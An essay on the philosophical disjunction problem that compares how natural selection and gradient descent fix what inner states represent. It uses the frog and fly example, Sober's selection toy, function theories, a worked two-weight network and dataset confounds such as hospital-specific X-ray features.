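# The disjunction problem in gradient-trained networks and in evolved organisms

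## What the disjunction problem is, and what would make it milder or harsher

The disjunction problem, in the philosophy of mind, is about what an inner state represents. Some states of brains, and perhaps of artificial neural networks, have content, meaning that they represent the world as being a certain way and so can be correct or mistaken. A theory of content has to explain why a state represents one property, rather than another property or "this or that", when the state's causes or history fit both properties. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the problem famous in the 1980s.

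Philosophers have mostly discussed the disjunction problem using examples from animals, whose inner states evolved by natural selection. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply it to machine learning and argue that a match between a network's activity and some feature of the world is not enough to determine what the activity represents. A network's inner states come from training, usually by gradient descent, which differs from evolution both in how it changes the learner and in the records it leaves. These differences might make the problem milder or harsher for networks than for animals. Hardly anyone has addressed that question directly, so an answer has to draw on work with other aims.

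### The frog and the pellet

The stock example is the leopard frog. When something small and dark moves past at the right distance and speed, the frog shoots out its tongue. Its eyesight is poor: as Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, describes it, the frog cannot tell a fly from a bee, or from a pellet that casts a similar moving shadow. This did its ancestors little harm, because in their surroundings enough of the small dark moving things were flies. (Real frogs eat more than flies. The literature mostly ignores this to keep the example simple.)

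The moving speck sets off an inner state in the frog that triggers the snap. That state could mean *fly*, *food*, or only *small, dark, moving thing*, and its meaning determines when the frog has made a mistake. When the frog snaps at an inedible pellet flicked past it, the state is false if it means *fly* or *food*, but true if it means *small, dark, moving thing*. When the frog snaps at an edible beetle, the state is false if it means *fly* but true if it means *food*. The frog snaps every time, so we can't tell from the snap which content the state has.

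### Causes alone leave no room for error

One might try to infer what a representation means from what causes it. Smoke means fire in this way, and the number of rings in a stump means the age of the tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* presents causal theories as attempts to refine this sense of meaning until it fits thoughts.

On the crudest version of the theory, a state R represents Fs if and only if the presence of an F is always what causes R. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and forms the belief she usually forms about cats. Intuitively, Joan is wrong. But because a fox has now caused a state of this type, the crude theory cannot give it the content *cat*. The content that fits all the causes is something like *cat or small fox*, and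 a belief with that content is true. The same happens with any other apparent mistake, because whatever causes the state is included in its content.

The problem can arise even without error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* mention a person who thinks of a dog on hearing someone ask what kind of animal Fido is. The question caused the thought and nobody made a mistake, but a causal theorist still has to explain why the thought does not mean *dog or question about Fido*. Causes also come in chains. Landau and Keren point out that a pattern of light and an image on the retina come between a dog and the brain state it produces, and it is unclear why that state should represent the dog rather than one of these.

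People who interpret neural networks face the same difficulty. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that many theories of content appeal to information, and that this appeal corresponds to a common way of interpreting a network's units. That method labels a unit "dog" if it activates when a picture shows a dog. If a horse in bad light also activates the unit, the label should be "dog or horse in bad light". A researcher who calls the response to the horse a mistake is relying on something besides what causes the unit to activate.

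### The appeal to selection

Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which content depends on function. These theories try to derive the difference between correct and mistaken representation from the difference biologists already draw between working and malfunctioning. On the usual account, a trait's function is its selected effect, the effect that explains why selection kept the trait. Hearts pump blood and also make thumping noises, but only the pumping explains why there are still hearts, so pumping is their function. A trait can have a function it fails to perform. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, even if it secretes none.

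Artiga states the theory in two steps. A state R represents a state of affairs S if and only if the mechanism that produces R has the function of producing it when S obtains. The mechanism has that function if and only if selection favoured it because it produced R when S obtained. The correlation between R and S can be loose, since it is enough that S is more probable given R than otherwise, P(S | R) > P(S), and that the link held often enough to bring an advantage. An alarm state in a nervous prey animal can therefore mean *predator* even if most of the alarms are false.

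This means that the state does not represent pellets. Ancestral frogs may sometimes have snapped at pellets or similar things, but those snaps contributed nothing to the mechanism's success (Bergman 2021, *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*).

The history need not be evolutionary. Several teleosemanticists accept that learning also creates functions, and Landau and Keren use the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version of this idea to apply the theory to networks. Whether gradient descent is a kind of selection is a separate dispute. Here it matters only that training, like evolution, is a history in which results shape inner states.

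### Fodor's objection

Fodor replied that appealing to selection only moves the problem. Suppose, unrealistically, that in the frog's world every fly is a small dark moving thing and every small dark moving thing is a fly. The two properties are then coextensive, so every snap at a fly in the frog's history was also a snap at a small dark moving thing, and if one was adaptive, so was the other. That history fits "a mechanism for detecting flies" and "a mechanism for detecting small dark moving things" equally well. If the choice between these descriptions is up to whoever is describing the frog, so is the content of its state, and the theory has not explained content in natural terms.

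"Selection for" behaves logically like "belief that". Someone may believe that Cicero was an orator without believing that Tully was, even though Cicero and Tully were the same man. Likewise, Fodor observes in *Against Darwinism* that a mechanism for catching flies is not thereby a mechanism for catching "ambient black nuisances", even where all and only the black nuisances are flies. Believers can draw such distinctions because they have minds, which natural selection lacks. Shapiro (1992) answered in *Darwin and Disjunction* that evolutionary theory needs the fine distinctions anyway, because a state counts as the solution to a problem of survival only under some descriptions, and the study of how animals forage depends on such descriptions. That shows that biologists need the distinction, but not yet what in nature it rests on.

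In the London Review of Books' *Letters* (2007), Fodor replied to critics who said that biologists can find out which trait mattered. He wrote that the puzzle was how selection itself could separate traits that always go together. One example in the letter is a peahen who has only ever seen big tails that were also colourful. An experimenter could build her a big drab tail, but there were none in her history.

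Some rival contents would remain even if the properties did not always occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes Fodor's problem from another, which Karen Neander illustrated with antelopes. A change in the shape of their haemoglobin increased their oxygen uptake, which let them move to higher ground, where richer summer pasture improved their health and their chances of breeding. Selection favoured the change for all of these effects. Similarly, the frog's detector responded to small dark moving things, and so caught flies, and so got food. Bergman, following Neander, calls the contents near the perceptible end of this chain "low" and those near the nourishing end "high". A low content makes the state true more often, while a high content makes a true state more valuable to the frog. Even in a pond full of inedible specks, where many small dark moving things are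 not food, each link of the chain would still help explain why the detector exists.

### Sober's toy

The best-known example used to answer Fodor is a child's toy that the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober first described in 1984. *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober 2010) describes a version containing balls of three sizes and a stack of disks with holes that get smaller from top to bottom. The large balls are all red, the medium ones yellow and the small ones green. When someone holds the toy upright and shakes it, the red balls stay on top, the yellow ones stop in the middle, and only the small green balls reach the bottom.

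In this batch, all the small balls are green and all the green balls are small, but the balls at the bottom got there because they are small. Sober says there was selection *of* small balls and *of* green balls, but selection *for* smallness alone. Selection for a trait means that having the trait causes success, which in nature is success in surviving and reproducing. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) defines selection of a trait as meaning only that individuals with the trait are fitter on average than individuals without it. The causal claim also implies that a small red ball would have fallen through and a large green one would not have, although neither was ever in the toy.

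So two properties can be coextensive and still differ in which one is selected for, and it does not take a mind to make that difference. In the toy, the holes make it. Fodor at first granted this about the toy and attributed it to the structure of the mechanism. Sober then asked why there should not be such mechanisms in nature. In a later book with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, Fodor wrote that one might equally say the toy sorts for colour, but Sober found them admitting the opposite one page earlier. It is hard to see a good answer to Sober here. Simon Blackburn had made much the same point in the London Review of Books' *Letters* (2007), using the example of the proteins that go into eyeballs. These proteins add a little weight to every animal with eyes, but the advantage comes from the sensitivity to light.

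The distinction also helps somewhat with the frog. Suppose that every fly in the pond had carried a mite, too small for a frog to see and too slight to feed it. *Fly* and *mite-carrier* would then have been coextensive, but the mites would have had no part in triggering the snap or nourishing the frog. There would have been selection of catching mite-carriers but no selection for it. The distinction rules out any candidate that had no causal role of this kind, even if it always occurred together with the others.

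### Where the toy stops helping

However, being a fly, being food and being a small dark moving thing all made a difference to selection. Many teleosemanticists have still tried to choose among them with Sober's distinction, using what Goode and Griffiths named the Target of Selection Argument. Artiga reconstructs it roughly as follows. If the dark specks had been pellets and not flies, the frog's detector would not have evolved. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved a detector for red triangles. The link with flies is therefore more robust, so the state means *fly*. Kim Sterelny drew that conclusion. Ruth Millikan took this style of argument further, reasoning that if flies had not been food, frogs would have evolved to detect whatever was, so the state means *food*.

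Goode and Griffiths objected in 1995 that this reasoning does not stop at food. If food had not enhanced fitness, frogs would have evolved to detect whatever did, so the state would mean *fitness-enhancing thing*. Artiga adds that the same reasoning would give that content to every other representation in nature. Goode and Griffiths thought the problem arose because Sober's test works only between competing properties, such as red and small. Red and coloured do not compete, because they belong to different levels of description, and they thought the same was true of the candidate contents of the frog's state. On their view, neuroanatomists can say that the frog represents moving dots and ecologists can say that it represents flies without disagreeing.

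Artiga argues that both sides misuse Sober's test. The test breaks down for red and coloured because nothing can be red without being coloured. But something can be a fly without being food, or food without being a fly, so Goode and Griffiths have not shown that the frog's candidates sit on different levels. The Target of Selection Argument fails for a different reason. Sober's test changes one property of the balls while the toy and the outcome stay the same. If the small balls were painted red, they would still end up at the bottom. But changing any of the frog's candidates would change the outcome. If flies had not been dark specks, or if dark specks had not been flies, or if flies had not been nutritious, the frogs would have died out or evolved some different detector. All the candidates were therefore causes, and Sober's test cannot rank them because it only separates causes from properties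 that accompany them without contributing to the outcome.

Artiga also objects that the argument makes content depend on the wrong facts. If flies had lacked the proteins that make them nourishing, frogs might have evolved to track those proteins in other prey, but only if other animals carried them and were not poisonous or too fast to catch. It would be strange if the meaning of a frog's state today depended on the speed of an animal that frogs never hunted.

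The charge that all the candidates were causes looks correct, so something besides the toy has to determine which one is the content. Neander counts only the properties the sensory system could respond to, and since a frog's eye is not sensitive to nutritional value, the state means *small, dark, moving thing*. For Millikan, the state means *food*, because food has to be present for the prey-catching system, which uses the signal, to do its job the way it did for the frog's ancestors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both theories have ample resources to fix a content. They fix different ones, however, and Bergman takes the lack of agreement, even about which answer a good theory should give, as a sign that the content of so simple a state really is indeterminate. Bergman considers this no more disastrous than vagueness, but Artiga worries that the indeterminacy would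 be hard to keep from spreading to more complex minds.

### Training a network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, most of them weights, which set how strongly the activity of one unit affects the next. Training usually starts from random weights. A program feeds the network some examples, such as short video clips, and measures the gap between the network's outputs and the right answers as a single number, the error. The program then works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and how steeply. It does this by backpropagation, which, as *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, works backwards through the layers using the chain rule of calculus. Together, these slopes make up the gradient. The program then changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers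 the error. The new weight is w − η · ∂E/∂w, where w is the old weight, E is the error, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this procedure with the next examples, often many thousands of times.

Such a network would face the frog's problem if it had to answer yes to clips with a fly and no to the rest, and if every fly in the clips, and nothing else, were small, dark and moving. No clip would contain a counterpart of the pellet, so a network that responds to flies and one that responds to small dark moving things could give the same answer to every clip, and their errors would then be equal.

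### Three questions

The disjunction problem may be milder for a training run than for evolution in one respect and harsher in another, so the comparison needs to be split into three questions. They apply to any history, whether a frog's evolution or a network's training.

The disjunction problem is milder when the history rules out more candidate properties. If a frog's pond contains both flies and pellets that are harmful to snap at, its history may rule out a candidate that a pond with only flies would leave. The more often two properties occurred separately, in cases where the difference affected the result, the fewer candidates remain. This variety helps when the candidates are coextensive, but it doesn't help choose between the links in the chain from speck to fly to food.

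The disjunction problem may be milder if something in the process favours one of the candidates. Sober's toy never held a small red ball, so its history does not distinguish size from colour, but its holes sort balls by size. A learner may have a similar bias, such as an eye that registers movement and not nourishment, or a network design that extracts one feature more easily than another. Theorists disagree about which kinds of favouring bear on content. Neander, unlike Millikan, would let the limits of the frog's eye determine content, so the same fact about a learner can make the problem milder on one theory and leave it unchanged on another.

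*Can an investigator find out which?* Fodor was right to keep this question apart from the other two, because what an experimenter can discover differs from what gives a state its content. The questions are still connected. Sober points out that biologists can ask what would happen if a heart pumped silently, or knock out one of two genes that always occur together, and that this helps to reveal the causes at work in a mindless process. But if nothing in the history or the process favoured any candidate, there is no answer to find, however good the records are.

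An experiment can also succeed without settling the dispute about content. The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented an example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The kimu are colour-blind animals until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things trigger. They enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red of the sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation only because it helps the kimu avoid the snorf. Pietroski says the kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if a red flag were planted there, which suggests that the state means *red*. Millikan holds that it means something like *fewer snorf this way*, because a state need not represent the property that causes it.

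## How natural selection and gradient descent give credit to a trait

Natural selection gives credit to traits through whole animals. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) quotes the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: the individuals in a population differ, some kinds survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect.

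### One generation of frogs

Suppose half the frogs in a pond have sharp movement detectors and half have dull ones. To keep things simple, these frogs copy themselves without mating. Each sharp-eyed frog catches enough flies to leave three offspring, each dull-eyed frog leaves one, and the parents die. Three quarters of the next generation are then sharp-eyed.

Biologists describe such changes in general with the Price equation, which Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes as Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ). Here θ is the trait's value (say 1 for sharp eyes and 0 for dull), θ̄ is its population average, and w is an animal's number of offspring divided by the average number. The last term covers differences between parents and their offspring, which are zero in this pond. The sharp-eyed frogs have w = 1.5 and the others w =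 0.5, so the covariance is 0.25, which equals the rise in θ̄ from one half to three quarters.

The calculation does not include how a detector works. Suppose all the sharp-eyed frogs, and no others, have spotted skin, which has no effect on their reproduction. Spots then have the same covariance with reproduction as sharp eyes do, and they spread just as fast. Sober mentions a real example, genetic hitchhiking, in which a useless or even harmful gene spreads because it lies close to a useful one on the chromosome.

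When there are several traits, Frank writes the change due to selection as Mf. The entries of f are partial regression coefficients, and each gives the difference one trait makes to reproduction when the others stay fixed. M contains the traits' variances and covariances. If a few frogs had spots without sharp eyes, the regression could give sharp eyes a coefficient of 1 and spots a coefficient of 0. Spots would still spread because they usually occur with sharp eyes, but we could see from f that there was selection of spots and no selection for them. If the two traits always occur together, any two coefficients that add up to 1 fit the data equally well. Only sharp eyes helped the frogs reproduce, but the same population would have resulted if only spots had helped.

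Sex improves matters. It reshuffles genes, so that sooner or later some spotted frogs have dull eyes and go hungry.

### One update of a network

Gradient descent trains a single network, here the one that has to answer yes to clips with a fly. Each slope in the gradient describes the effect of slightly changing one weight alone, but the program computes it without changing any weight. One backward pass gives the slopes for a million weights, whereas a breeder of networks would have to build a great many variants and compare their scores. The program then changes all the weights together, overwriting the old ones.

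Because the slopes are calculated from the wiring and the current activity, a weight that has no effect on the output gets no credit for the success of its neighbours. If all the weights leading out of a unit are zero, the unit does not affect the output, so the slopes for the weights leading into it are also zero and plain gradient descent does not change those weights. Two weights that have risen and fallen together since training began can still have different slopes at the next step. A useful weight may have useless side effects, as a heart makes noise, but gradient descent has no close counterpart of the gene for spots.

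Each slope gives the effect on the error of a tiny change in one weight while the others stay fixed, but the program changes all the weights at once. If the step is too large, two changes that would each lower the error alone can raise it together, and plain gradient descent keeps the new weights without checking whether the error fell. A frog's number of offspring reflects the full-sized effects of a new detector and all the frog's other traits working together. Selection is therefore a good test of whole combinations but a poor guide to which trait in a combination made the difference, while the gradient has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

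### Does an update give anything a function?

Teleosemantics requires more than this because it ties content to function, and on the selected-effects account a trait gets its function from selection. It is not obvious that gradient descent is a form of selection.

The traditional account of function covers only things that reproduce. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, widens it so that a trait's function is the activity that contributed to its differential reproduction or retention within a population. Garson adds retention mainly because of the brain. When a rat is born, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre, and two weeks later only one still does. These synapses have no offspring, but they competed for a single place, and on Garson's account the winner's function is the activity that led to its retention.

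The words "within a population" exclude cases like rocks on a beach. Hard rocks outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks hardness is their function. Garson argues that the rocks don't form a population, because how long one lasts doesn't depend on the others. Karen Neander objected that rocks in a pile wear each other down. Garson answers by measuring how closely the members of a group affect one another. In a pyramid of ten rocks, 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch, which gives a score of 0.4, so the pile is not much of a population. The synapses on one muscle fibre score close to 1, because if one succeeds, all the rest fail.

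Gradient descent does badly by this standard. The network does not compete with other networks, and its weights do not compete with each other, since they all stay and one can grow without another shrinking. Garson does not count a rather similar process in the brain, Hebb's rule, by which the connection between two neurons strengthens when one frequently activates the other. Garson holds that without competition, the rule can at most amplify functions that already exist. A laboratory that trains ten networks and keeps the best one has a population, but this choice explains little about why the chosen network's weights detect flies, because the updates had already shaped them to do so.

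One reply is that selection does not need a population. Arthur describes a wider process, cumulative selection, with three conditions: a system's features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and each state's persistence is similar to that of the states just before it. The example, adapted from Richard Dawkins, is a combination lock with 23 wheels of letters and one correct phrase. Someone who tried a new random combination every second would need about 10²⁵ years to find the phrase. If each correct letter stays fixed once found, the search takes about ten minutes on a single lock.

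Arthur argues that stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of training, meets Lewontin's conditions. The random choice of examples at each step makes the weights vary. Weights near the best values get smaller gradients, so they last longer than weights far from them. The small step size keeps each state close to the one before. Arthur anticipates the objection that this variation is not random, since the gradient directs it, and replies that including such biased searches does little harm. We still count selective breeding as meeting the conditions, although breeders control the variation.

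That comparison is not very close, because a breeder chooses among puppies that exist, while the gradient determines the one variant that comes next. It also seems wrong to make a trait's function depend on chance. If the program used every training clip at every step, the updates would involve no randomness, and Arthur's first condition would fail. The resulting fly detector might still work the same way, and it would be odd if it lacked a function for that reason.

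(Arthur's conditions also exclude sieves, which filter a fixed stock and generate no new variation. Sober's toy is a sieve of this sort. So a process can separate a cause from its companions without being cumulative selection, and whether a process confers functions is partly independent of how finely it gives credit.)

Frank finds a closer mathematical similarity between natural selection and gradient descent. A single equation, Δθ = Mf + b + ξ, covers both, along with most other learning algorithms. The force f is the slope of performance, M rescales the step, b is a bias such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is noise. As a population clusters around its average, the regression coefficients in f become gradients, so selection in a nearly uniform population takes the same form as an update to a single network.

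This connection is real, but it cannot settle whether gradient descent confers functions. Frank describes the equation as a notational partition of change into parts. It fits almost anything that improves, so it would fit gradient descent in either case. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls it "taxonomic rather than generative". The equation sorts the parts of an algorithm under headings without showing what evolutionary mechanism, if any, could carry out the algorithm.

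### Functions without rivals

Another reply drops the requirement of a population and asks only that a thing's effects explain why it is there. That condition alone is too broad. In Christopher Boorse's counterexample, a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons everyone who comes to mend it. The leak meets the condition, but poisoning repairers is not its function.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, avoids such cases with a list instead of a general formula. An output is a stabilised function of a system if producing it has helped such systems succeed in evolution, helped the organism that produces it survive, or contributed through learning to the system's disposition to produce it. Shea argues that the three belong together because in nature they tend to accompany outcomes that a creature brings about robustly, in response to different inputs and under different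 conditions. Learning from feedback counts on its own, and Shea does not require competing learners. Deliberate design can also give a system a task, but Shea treats it separately because it depends on a designer's mind.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, applies this way of thinking to AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that learned by gradient descent to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Butlin tests it against conditions that the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed for agency. An internal state has to correlate with some feature of the environment, the system has to learn to produce a certain output when in that state, and the learning has to happen partly because of the correlation. AlexNet seems to meet these conditions. Some pattern of its activity correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connects that pattern to the answer "panda" because of that correlation.

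Butlin does not conclude that AlexNet is an agent. The network's answers have no effect on which picture comes next, so it cannot learn to give one answer for the sake of a later one. Butlin attributes goals only to systems that learn from rewards over a whole series of actions, as in reinforcement learning. But a network's features can have functions even if the network has no goals, just as a heart has a function but no goals. On Butlin's account, when learning stabilises a feature, the feature's function is to produce the effect that caused learning to stabilise it.

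The wider view seems better, and Garson's own reasoning points towards it. Garson gives synapses functions because doing so accounts for the difference between function and accident, the use of functions to explain why something is there, and the possibility of malfunction. All three apply to a trained fly detector. Its weights have their values because those values lowered the error, not because they warm the chip. If someone corrupts half of the weights, the detector fails at what training shaped it to do. Garson added the requirement of a population to exclude rocks and stars, but a requirement of feedback on performance would also exclude them, since they receive none. Garson would probably resist this conclusion, having argued elsewhere against theories on which a feedback loop is enough without selection.

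Anyone who agrees with Garson can still appeal to Millikan's derived functions. A learning mechanism has its own function, and its products inherit functions from it. But inherited functions can be very unspecific. Shea's example is classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one stimulus goes with another. Before the new association affects behaviour, its only function is to track something useful that correlates with the input. A theory that gave networks only derived functions might therefore make the disjunction problem worse for them.

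Even if training confers functions directly, the disjunction problem remains. Dretske's third condition requires that learning happened because the state correlated with pandas. If every panda in the training pictures sat among bamboo, the state correlated equally well with bamboo, and we need to know which correlation explains the learning.

Shea's account helps with long causal chains. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help to explain why it keeps reaching, but only getting the grape does so directly. A classifier's causal chain is much shorter, because the program compares the network's answer with the label and nothing like eating follows. Training directly stabilises agreement with the label, which does not settle what in the picture the inner state tracks.

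### A mind or a law

Sober's reconstruction of Fodor's challenge starts from counterfactuals. If there was selection for trait T and not for T*, a trait that always occurs with T, then T would have spread without T*, and T* would not have spread without T. On this argument, either a mind that selects or laws about selection must make these statements true.

Fodor illustrates selection by a breeder with Granny, who grows zinnias to sell at the market. The zinnias that sell best also have the most elaborate roots, but Granny selects them for their price, so she would still choose the best sellers if they had short roots. Natural selection has no intentions. In their replies to critics in the paperback of *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say they do not deny the causal facts, or that scientists can discover them. Natural selection, they write, "can't look inside,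 and it can't run experiments". It responds only to correlations between traits and fitness, and two traits that always occur together have the same correlation with fitness.

The remaining option is laws of evolution. The two authors accept that such laws might determine which trait gets the credit, but they doubt that any exist. They argue that nobody has produced an example and that such laws would be impossibly complicated. The law of gravity needs variables only for masses and distances. A law that determined fitness would have to cover every kind of creature in every kind of environment, and Central Park alone has more than ten thousand species.

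Sober thinks this requirement is too strict. Biologists have many models of limited scope that support counterfactuals. For example, in a population with random mating, where sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, a surplus of males causes selection for producing daughters. Sober regards such models as mathematical truths when carefully stated. They count as laws only if laws need not be empirical, in which case biology has many laws. If laws must be empirical, then selection does not require them.

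The case for laws is much easier to make for a network. The update rule depends on little besides the weights, the inputs, the right answers and the step size, and popular variants add only a few terms, which are just as explicit. The rule applies at every step and determines what would have happened with different clips, different answers or different starting weights. The argument requires a generalisation that supports counterfactuals, and this rule qualifies regardless of the fact that it is a program engineers chose to run.

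The objection that selection has no access to internal mechanisms also fails for gradient descent. Backpropagation calculates, for each weight, how much the error would change if that weight alone changed slightly. One weight, and not its neighbour, can therefore be responsible for a fall in the error without a mind being involved. This answers the second half of the dilemma for gradient descent, whether or not Sober's answer works for evolution.

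The same holds for some properties of the world. Mites like those on the frog's flies would be too small to change any pixel of a clip, so they would not affect any update, and the trained network would be the same without them.

### Where the rule cannot choose

The situation changes when both properties reach the network. For example, a tiny network could receive two numbers for each clip. The number a is 1 if something small, dark and moving appears and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if wings appear and 0 otherwise. The output is y = ua + vb, where u and v are the weights. The right answer t is 1 for clips with a fly and 0 for the rest. If the error is E = ½(y − t)², its slope is (y − t)a with respect to u and (y − t)b with respect to v.

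If everything small, dark and moving in the clips has wings, and nothing else does, then a always equals b. The two slopes are then equal, so every update changes u and v by the same amount and keeps the gap between them fixed. Suppose they start at u = 0.3 and v = 0.1. Training stops when they add up to 1, at 0.6 and 0.4. If they start at 0.1 and 0.3 instead, they end at 0.4 and 0.6. Both networks answer every training clip perfectly. But when a wingless pellet flies past, the first network outputs 0.6 and the second outputs 0.4, so they disagree if anything above 0.5 counts as a yes.

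The update rule fully explains all of this, and one could follow it step by step through a whole run. But it doesn't favour wings over small, dark, moving things, or the reverse. The training clips determined the sum of the two weights, and the starting values determined the difference between them.

Fodor would want to know what would have happened if the two properties had not always occurred together. The rule gives an exact result for any clip we add with a right answer, but it does not determine what that answer should be. If we add a wingless pellet with the answer no, training takes u to 0 and v to 1. If the answer for the same pellet is yes, training takes u to 1 and v to 0.

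For evolution, there is a fact about what snapping at pellets would have done for frogs, because a pellet contains no food whether or not any frog ever snapped at one. Fodor observes that frogs that snapped at both flies and pellets would do better in a world with edible pellets, but frogs don't live in that world. For a network that learns from labels, the corresponding fact depends on a label that nobody wrote, and it is hard to see what could supply it except the trainer's purposes. So gradient descent has the law that Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini found missing in biology, but the training clips contain nothing that corresponds to a fly's food value or a pellet's lack of it.

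### The two kinds of search on the same networks

The two processes might still tend to build different things. Kumar, Clune, Lehman and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared evolved and gradient-trained networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes a point's position and returns its brightness or colour, so one can also draw each inner unit's contribution as a picture. The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by picking the ones they liked as parents for the next batch. One of these images was a skull, and the researchers used gradient descent to train networks of the same layout to reproduce it.

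The evolved and trained networks produced matching images of a skull, but their internal structure differed. In the evolved network, changing a single weight could open and close the skull's mouth. In the trained networks, similar changes mostly distorted the picture in ways that did not correspond to any part of a skull. The researchers call this disorganised structure a fractured entangled representation.

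If this held generally, it would matter for content, because it is easier to say what a state represents when the state has one recognisable job. But the experiment changed more than the method of giving credit. Picbreeder's visitors picked images they found attractive over many generations, without trying to make a skull, while gradient descent was fitting one fixed picture from the start. The visitors were also people, who tend to notice mouths and faces. The difference may be due to the long, undirected search or to human taste, rather than to selection itself.

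Theory suggests that natural selection and gradient descent can act similarly when they optimize for the same thing. Whitelam and colleagues (2021) showed that randomly mutating a network's weights, and accepting or rejecting each mutation according to how it affects performance, approximates gradient descent with added noise. Grimmer considers this result useful for engineers but of little help to biologists, because the rule for accepting mutations comes from physics. Kucharavy and colleagues (2023) instead started from a population genetics model and also derived stochastic gradient descent as a limit.

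Evolution strategies are algorithms that fall between natural selection and gradient descent. They usually make many randomly altered copies of a network, score each copy as a whole, and move the original towards the copies that did well. Credit goes to whole networks, as it goes to whole frogs in natural selection. But the copies typically last for one round and leave no descendants, and the algorithm uses their averaged scores to estimate a gradient.

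Grimmer's stricter test is whether an algorithm faithfully simulates evolution in organisms that reproduce asexually. The derivation divides a large population into many small lineages and follows the average of each. A lineage climbs the fitness gradient, with its own variance acting as the step size, and also drifts at random. For the variances to add up, the drift must have variance W = μ²I − (V′ − V), to a first approximation. Here μ is the size of mutations, I is the identity matrix, and V and V′ are the variance of the lineage in one generation and the next. With this noise added, stochastic gradient descent and many related algorithms meet the test. Adam meets it only after a change to the way it carries momentum from earlier steps.

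The noise matters most where the data do not distinguish two properties. When a lineage's variance stays constant, W is μ²I, so the noise is equal and independent in every direction. In the network with two weights, selection would keep the sum of u and v close to 1, because straying from it lowers performance. Nothing would constrain the difference between them, so it would drift randomly over many generations. A lineage that began by relying on wings could end up relying on small, dark, moving things without any change in performance. Plain gradient descent never changes the difference, even when it picks its clips at random, because every clip changes both weights by the same amount.

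## How far training data and ecological history separate properties

One labelled clip of a wingless pellet would have broken the tie in the two-weight network. The difficulty of the disjunction problem therefore depends a good deal on how often training data or an organism's ecological history includes cases like the pellet.

### Counting the candidates

Suppose an inner state could have come to track any of 1,000 alternatives to the target, the property that determines success. Suppose also that in each new kind of situation, each alternative has an even chance of matching the target, meaning that it is present where the target is present and absent where the target is absent. A learner that tracked a mismatched alternative would get bad results there, so the history rules that alternative out. If the kinds of situation are independent, each one removes about half of the remaining alternatives,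 and the expected number left after k kinds is 1,000 × (½)ᵏ. That is about 31 after five kinds and about one after ten.

More training data or more generations help separate the candidate properties only if they include new kinds of situation. Another thousand clips of the same pond mostly repeat situations that have already failed to separate the remaining candidates, and so do another thousand generations of frogs in a pond that never changes.

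Real properties are much harder to separate than this, because they come in clusters. Animals with feathers also have beaks and lay eggs, so a new habitat with one of these properties usually has the others. If each candidate had a nine in ten chance of matching the target in each kind of situation, about 349 of the 1,000 would remain after ten kinds, and it would take about 66 to get down to one. The tests also aren't independent. Whatever made a candidate match the target in the spring pond, such as nearly all the insects there being edible, is probably still true in the summer pond.

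Some pairs of properties always occur together because a law of nature ties each to the other. For example, the frequency of light in a vacuum fixes its wavelength, and near the Earth's surface a heavier object always has more mass. More variety in the training data or the habitat cannot separate such properties, because no data set or habitat contains a counterexample to a law of nature. This limit applies equally to networks and organisms.

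An object and the sensory pattern it produces are nearly as hard to separate. A fly affects a frog only through the light that reaches the frog's eye, and it affects a network only through pixels. Variety helps a little, because flies at different distances and in different light produce different patterns, and a state that responds to all of them is not tracking any single one. But one of these patterns is present whenever the frog detects a fly, so variety does not separate the fly from the disjunction of all the patterns. A decoy can produce one of the patterns without a fly, and snapping at it may harm the frog, but no frog could evolve to snap at the fly and ignore a decoy that looks exactly the same. Millikan can still point out that only the flies provided food, but that is a fact about the consequences of snapping, and more variety would not have let the frog respond to it.

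Training data and ecological history also fail to rule out artificial candidates, such as "a fly in the kinds of situation met so far, or a pellet in any other kind". One can build a property like this for any finite history, however varied. Only a preference in the learner or a restriction in the theory of content could exclude it.

### One hospital, one camera, one level

Training data often cover fewer kinds of situation than an organism's ancestors encountered. A fixed camera records the same background every day, and in the training levels of the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end. A frog's ancestors lived through wet and dry years and met several kinds of prey and predator. Some of the animals around them were mimics. A hoverfly, for example, has a wasp's stripes but no sting, so over generations insect-eating birds meet striped insects both with and without stings,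 and the difference matters to the birds.

Chest X-rays are a well-documented example of the effects of narrow training data. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) examined networks trained on X-rays from different American hospital systems. A network trained to identify the hospital system was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 images from the National Institutes of Health. When the researchers divided such images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty. The corners were especially informative.

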